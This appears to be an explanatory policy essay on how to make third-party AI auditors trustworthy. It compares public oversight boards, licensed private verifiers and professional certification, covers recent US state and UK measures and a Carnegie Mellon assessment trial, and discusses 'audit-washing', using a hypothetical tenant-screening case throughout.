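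Audit methods also go out of date quickly. An auditor may spend a year developing a good test for a chatbot, and by then the company may mainly sell agents. Under the proposal, auditors would attach conditions to each conclusion so that it expires when the system changes in an important way. They would review management once or twice a year, examine each major release or incident as it happened, and use automatic monitoring for settings that change daily. Continuous monitoring would catch changes that a yearly audit misses. But the data would come through the company's own systems, so auditors would still need a way to check that the data were complete.

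Some critics would put less effort into audits and more into law. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only strong liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the harm. The proposal treats audits as a complement to regulation, and audits could give courts and regulators the evidence they need about what a company knew and did. In a purely voluntary system, careful companies would pay for thorough audits and perhaps delay their products, while a less careful competitor could avoid both and gain customers. Requiring equally deep audits of every frontier developer would remove that advantage.

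## Proposals to accredit auditors and connect overseers

No public body approves New York's bias auditors, and the AI companies that signed the White House accord can probably choose their own auditors. Reformers have proposed three ways to make auditors more trustworthy: having a public board supervise them, requiring private verifiers to hold a government licence, and making auditing a profession whose members must qualify.

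A hypothetical case shows how these designs differ. A company sells landlords a program that searches eviction records. An auditor finds that the program attributes someone else's eviction to 2% of all applicants, but to 6% of those with Hispanic surnames, because it matches people by name alone. The company asks the auditor to leave this finding out of the report.

### A public board

Raji and colleagues propose an oversight board, inside a public agency or as a separate public-interest institution. The board would set standards for audits and discipline auditors who broke its rules. Ideally, a regulator or accrediting body would choose the auditor, or a central fund would pay. Every report would go into a registry, with summaries available to the public or to vetted people.

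In the example, the auditor would register the report without letting the company edit it, and the regulator would learn of the false matches directly. But the board supervises auditors, not screening companies, so someone else would have to make the company repair its program. The regulator could bring a case, or rejected tenants could sue. Raji and colleagues deliberately leave open whether legislation, regulation or self-regulation should create the system, so they do not specify who must act.

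The tenants could also start the process themselves. The design includes a national incident database, modelled on those for drug side effects and aviation safety, where anyone could report harm from an algorithm. A single report of a false eviction record would look like a clerical error, but 40 such reports from 12 cities would give officials a reason to order an audit. Complaints can be good evidence; in one study of nursing homes, they predicted how well a home did at its next inspection.

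However, some groups complain less than others. For example, residents of poorer and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report bad street conditions to city hotlines. Officials would therefore have to seek out reports as well as wait for them. Tenants can't report a program they have never heard of, so Raji and colleagues also want organisations to disclose which algorithms they use.

A shared database could also connect companies that have the same fault. At a 2024 workshop, the Google DeepMind researcher Nicholas Carlini said it was unclear whom to tell about a flaw in a model that other companies build on, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Suppose the screening company rents its name-matching software from a supplier with nine other customers. If an audit found a fault in the software, the other nine could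 learn of it from the database without waiting for their own audits.

Outsiders who look for such faults face legal risks. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying how it delivers advertisements. Many speakers at the workshop wanted a "safe harbour", a legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith. One of them, Harley Geiger, said that existing law covers security testing but should explicitly cover research on problems such as bias.

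To protect trade secrets, Raji and colleagues suggest following the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition software through an interface so that companies need not hand over their models. They would let academics, journalists, law firms and public-interest groups qualify for access. An auditor who sold a company's secrets to a competitor could lose its credentials.

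A public body still needs outside researchers, as NIST's record shows. For years, NIST did not measure whether face recognition worked equally well for different groups. It began measuring this after researchers published the Gender Shades audit, and found that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

### The precedent in company accounts

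The closest precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which was set up after the Enron scandal and inspects the auditors of American companies. Raji and colleagues cite a study which found that these inspections improved audit quality by prompting weaker auditors to leave the market.

In the tenant example, an inspector who opened the auditor's files could discover that the auditor had measured the false matches and then left them out of its report. This would make it riskier for the auditor to grant the company's request, even if the company still paid for the audit.

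The accounting precedent fits AI auditing imperfectly. If weak auditors leave, average quality rises even if nobody who stays does better work. A market with hundreds of accounting firms can absorb those departures, but only a few organisations can examine a frontier AI company. The accounting board's inspectors also have detailed professional standards to apply, while AI auditors have few. If a firm fixes a defect within 12 months, the board does not publish it, which gives the firm a good reason to improve but may leave its clients' investors unaware of the problem.

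There is better evidence for inspecting auditors' work than for restricting who may become an auditor. Several studies found that stricter or looser licensing requirements made no meaningful difference to the quality of American accountants. Raji and colleagues therefore prefer accreditation by a professional organisation to government licences, which also tend to reduce the supply of auditors. Among the third-party audit schemes they compared, all six in which the auditee chooses and pays the auditor require the auditor to be accredited.

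### Licensed private verifiers

Under the second design, sometimes called a regulatory market, the government sets safety goals and licenses private organisations to check whether companies meet them. American bills call these verifiers independent verification organisations. Fathom, a group that campaigns for the idea, outlines a version in *Independent oversight marketplace for AI*. Each verifier would develop its own technical criteria, and companies that volunteered for certification would receive a seal of approval if they passed.

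If the screening company had hired such a verifier, the verifier should refuse the seal. The company could then repair its program, go without a seal or try a more lenient verifier. In a purely voluntary scheme, the company would not have to address the false matches, and landlords might learn only that the product was uncertified.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two members of Congress released in June 2026, has stronger consequences. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, a federal centre would license verifiers to monitor frontier models for catastrophic risk. A verifier that found a system out of compliance would notify the attorneys general of the US and participating states, who could then decide whether to ask a court to stop or penalise the company. This would not help the tenants, because false eviction records are not a catastrophic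 risk.

States have gone further than Congress, which has not enacted the draft. In April 2026 Virginia ordered a study of the idea, according to Fathom (2026), and Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot the next month. In July Illinois made yearly independent audits mandatory for major frontier developers. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that in September California adopted two laws, one creating a framework for verifiers (SB 813) and the other a state register of AI auditors (AB 1405). California is due to certify verifiers by 2028 (Stan, *California is deciding who may verify AI*, 2026).

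The California register may give the public a way to challenge auditors. Under a July 2025 version of the bill, anyone could report an auditor's misconduct to a state agency. A tenant could have complained that the auditor hid the false matches, but the complaint would not have opened an inquiry into the screening program itself. The agency expected the programme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *AB 1405*, 2025). An early version of the bill, which the California Assembly analysed, covered only audits that state law requires. California's frontier AI law requires no audits, so if the final act kept that limit, the register will matter more once legislators make some audits compulsory.

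To protect secrets, Illinois requires auditors to follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules, but it also requires that auditors receive all necessary materials (DLA Piper, 2026). These requirements could conflict if a developer's security rules are strict enough to slow the audit. There may also be too few auditors. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026), a column for accountants, argues that the Illinois law describes a profession that does not exist.

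The best argument for private verifiers is that they can hire specialists and change their tests faster than a government agency. Even Raji and colleagues, who favour a public board, think governments lack the capacity to inspect AI themselves. The main danger is that verifiers compete for clients by being lenient, as Gujarat's auditors seem to have done.

Whether a licence prevents this depends on how often the government checks. Suppose a verifier has 20 clients that each pay $500,000 a year. If it honestly fails one of them, it may lose that client's $500,000. If it passes the client and the government finds out, it may lose its licence and all $10 million. Leniency therefore pays if the chance of discovery is below 500,000 / 10,000,000, or 5%. A government that rechecked one certificate in 50 would not deter the verifier, but one that rechecked one in ten would, provided that the second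 team usually found the fault. (The calculation ignores reputation, which would give some verifiers another reason to be strict.)

### A qualified profession

Britain has started with the people who check AI systems. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses "assurance" for audits and other ways of checking whether an AI system is trustworthy. It reports that more than 524 companies, with about 12,500 employees, sell assurance in the British market, but concludes that the quality of their services is unclear. Some existing certificates are offered as proof of competence in AI assurance, but the national accreditation service has not accredited any of the organisations that issue them.

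The government considered certifying individuals, certifying audit procedures and accrediting whole firms. It chose to begin with individuals. Few technical standards exist for the other two, and officially certifying a procedure could give the impression that experts agree on it when they do not yet. Certification can also be slow. Under one international scheme for cybersecurity products, it took six months to a year on average.

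A consortium will first write a voluntary code of ethics, list the skills auditors need and work out what information they require from clients. Professional certification or registration would come later. The government has also set aside £11 million for new assurance methods.

In the tenant example, a good code would forbid the auditor from hiding the false matches, and a certified auditor who hid them could lose the certificate. But the report would go to the company that commissioned it. Unless a law or contract required more, the auditor would not have to tell a regulator, landlord or tenant, and the company would not have to act on the findings.

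For *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology interviewed 15 people who work in or know the auditing field. The interviewees broadly agreed that auditors need technical, legal and risk-management knowledge, probably spread across a team. They disagreed about who should certify auditors, and many suggested their own organisation. Two wanted regulators to be able to act against people who violate professional norms.

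Certificates may also go out of date. One interviewee estimated that methods for evaluating AI agents are "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. If experienced auditors see no need for a certificate, holding one could become a sign of inexperience. Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks for different specialisms, which would at least keep an expert in hiring tools from appearing qualified to examine a frontier model.

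Evidence from food safety suggests that training auditors is worthwhile. In one study cited by Raji and colleagues, inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. Better-trained auditors might therefore agree more often on whether a 6% false-match rate is acceptable, but training does not oblige clients to publish audit findings.

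### Money, secrets and complaints

| | Public board | Licensed verifiers | Qualified profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the auditor | Preferably a central fund | Usually the company under audit | Usually the client |
| Who can remove a bad auditor | The board or an accrediting body | The licensing agency | Undecided in Britain; perhaps a professional body or regulator |
| How secrets stay protected | Controlled access to the model; limited publication | Confidentiality duties | Secure testing environments; guidelines on what to share |
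| How affected people can start an inquiry | A report to the incident database | A complaint to an existing authority | A complaint to an existing authority |

These designs are compatible. A public board could inspect licensed firms that employ certified auditors, and all of them could use one incident database. But none of the designs by itself would require the screening company to stop attributing other people's evictions to applicants. Legislators would also have to set a deadline for fixing problems and give someone the power to enforce it. The EU's Digital Services Act has a weaker requirement, that platforms respond to their auditors' recommendations.

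### The Carnegie Mellon trial

Any of these supervisors would need a method that different auditors could apply in the same way. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, developed one at Carnegie Mellon University and tried it on two real systems.

The assessor first identifies the people in six roles, from an organisation's leaders to the communities that a system affects, and interviews them about each stage of the system's life. The assessor also collects the data, code, models and documents, then fills in a table of good practice, rating each aspect of the system as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. Each aspect gets one rating for how the team worked and another for the result. For example, a team might carefully study how a new tool would fit into existing work but still build one that fits badly. The final report gives one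 of four overall grades, the lowest meaning that the assessor had too little access to judge.

The researchers interviewed four people about a tool that labelled business documents at a large private firm, and seven about a tool that helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. They revised the method after the first case. They also gave six experts a ten-minute presentation and asked for their views.

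At the private firm, a manager said the project came from pressure to show that the business was doing something with AI. Nobody had adequately consulted the intended users, and a designer described "building something that no one was asking for". The firm never put the tool into use. At the housing agency, a staff member who used the tool wanted to know how it affected people but had no way to find out. Staff turnover had also left gaps in what people remembered. Kim and colleagues conclude that outsiders should assess a project early, when it is still cheap to change or abandon.

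A test of the model alone would have missed these useful findings. But they came from interviews, and the researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance records or documents, so the trial barely tested the half of the method that concerns results. By the method's own standards, an assessor with so little material might have had to give the lowest grade. The researchers also interviewed nobody from the communities affected by the housing tool, and one user doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions.

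The trial had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the method finds more problems than an ordinary review, or whether organisations improve afterwards. The researchers were testing their own design, and part of their funding came from PwC, a consultancy that sells assurance services. They present the results as early evidence. The experts mostly found the method clear and comprehensive, but one could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to it voluntarily. Another thought it was less suitable for general-purpose AI.

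### Audit-washing

Some critics think more audits could make matters worse. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses "audit-washing" for audits that give false assurance about problematic or illegal practices. Even an honest, careful audit can give false assurance if the standard it applies is weak.

Suppose the standard for tenant screening requires only that a company have a procedure for correcting errors. A screening company has one, so a fully independent auditor truthfully certifies it. Before certification, the company's program made 100 false matches a month, and landlords who double-checked the records caught 30 of them. Landlords trust the certificate, so they now check less and catch only 10. The number of tenants with uncorrected false records rises from 70 to 90 a month, although the program has not changed. Accrediting the auditor would strengthen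 this effect by making the certificate more credible.

Real audits have had similar weaknesses. An outside privacy assessment of Google, of a kind American regulators often require in settlements, suggested perfect compliance. Yet in the same period Google lost several court rulings, some of which suggested that it had violated wiretapping law. Such assessments measure a company against its own goals rather than an outside standard.

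Better-qualified auditors would not have solved the problem with Facebook's civil rights audit, which was that the company had not committed to following the auditors' advice. They criticised the company severely in 2020, but Sheryl Sandberg, then its chief operating officer, said it would not make every change they wanted.

Defenders of early audits reply that standards improve through use. Some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed saw even New York's narrow hiring law as a step towards making audits normal. Audits can also supply the evidence for better standards, as Gender Shades did for an industry standard on facial analysis. Repeated audits revealed that Facebook still discriminated in job and housing advertisements after promising to stop. Waiting for a perfect standard could also take a very long time, because building tests that reliably measure what assessors want remains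 "notoriously difficult", according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

This reply is more convincing for published measurements than for seals. If the auditor publishes the 2% and 6% false-match rates, a landlord or regulator can apply a stricter limit than the official one, and next year's auditor can check for improvement. People who rely on a seal can't see those figures. Supervisors could therefore require auditors to publish their main measurements from the start, and allow seals only once the standard includes a limit that a bad system would fail.
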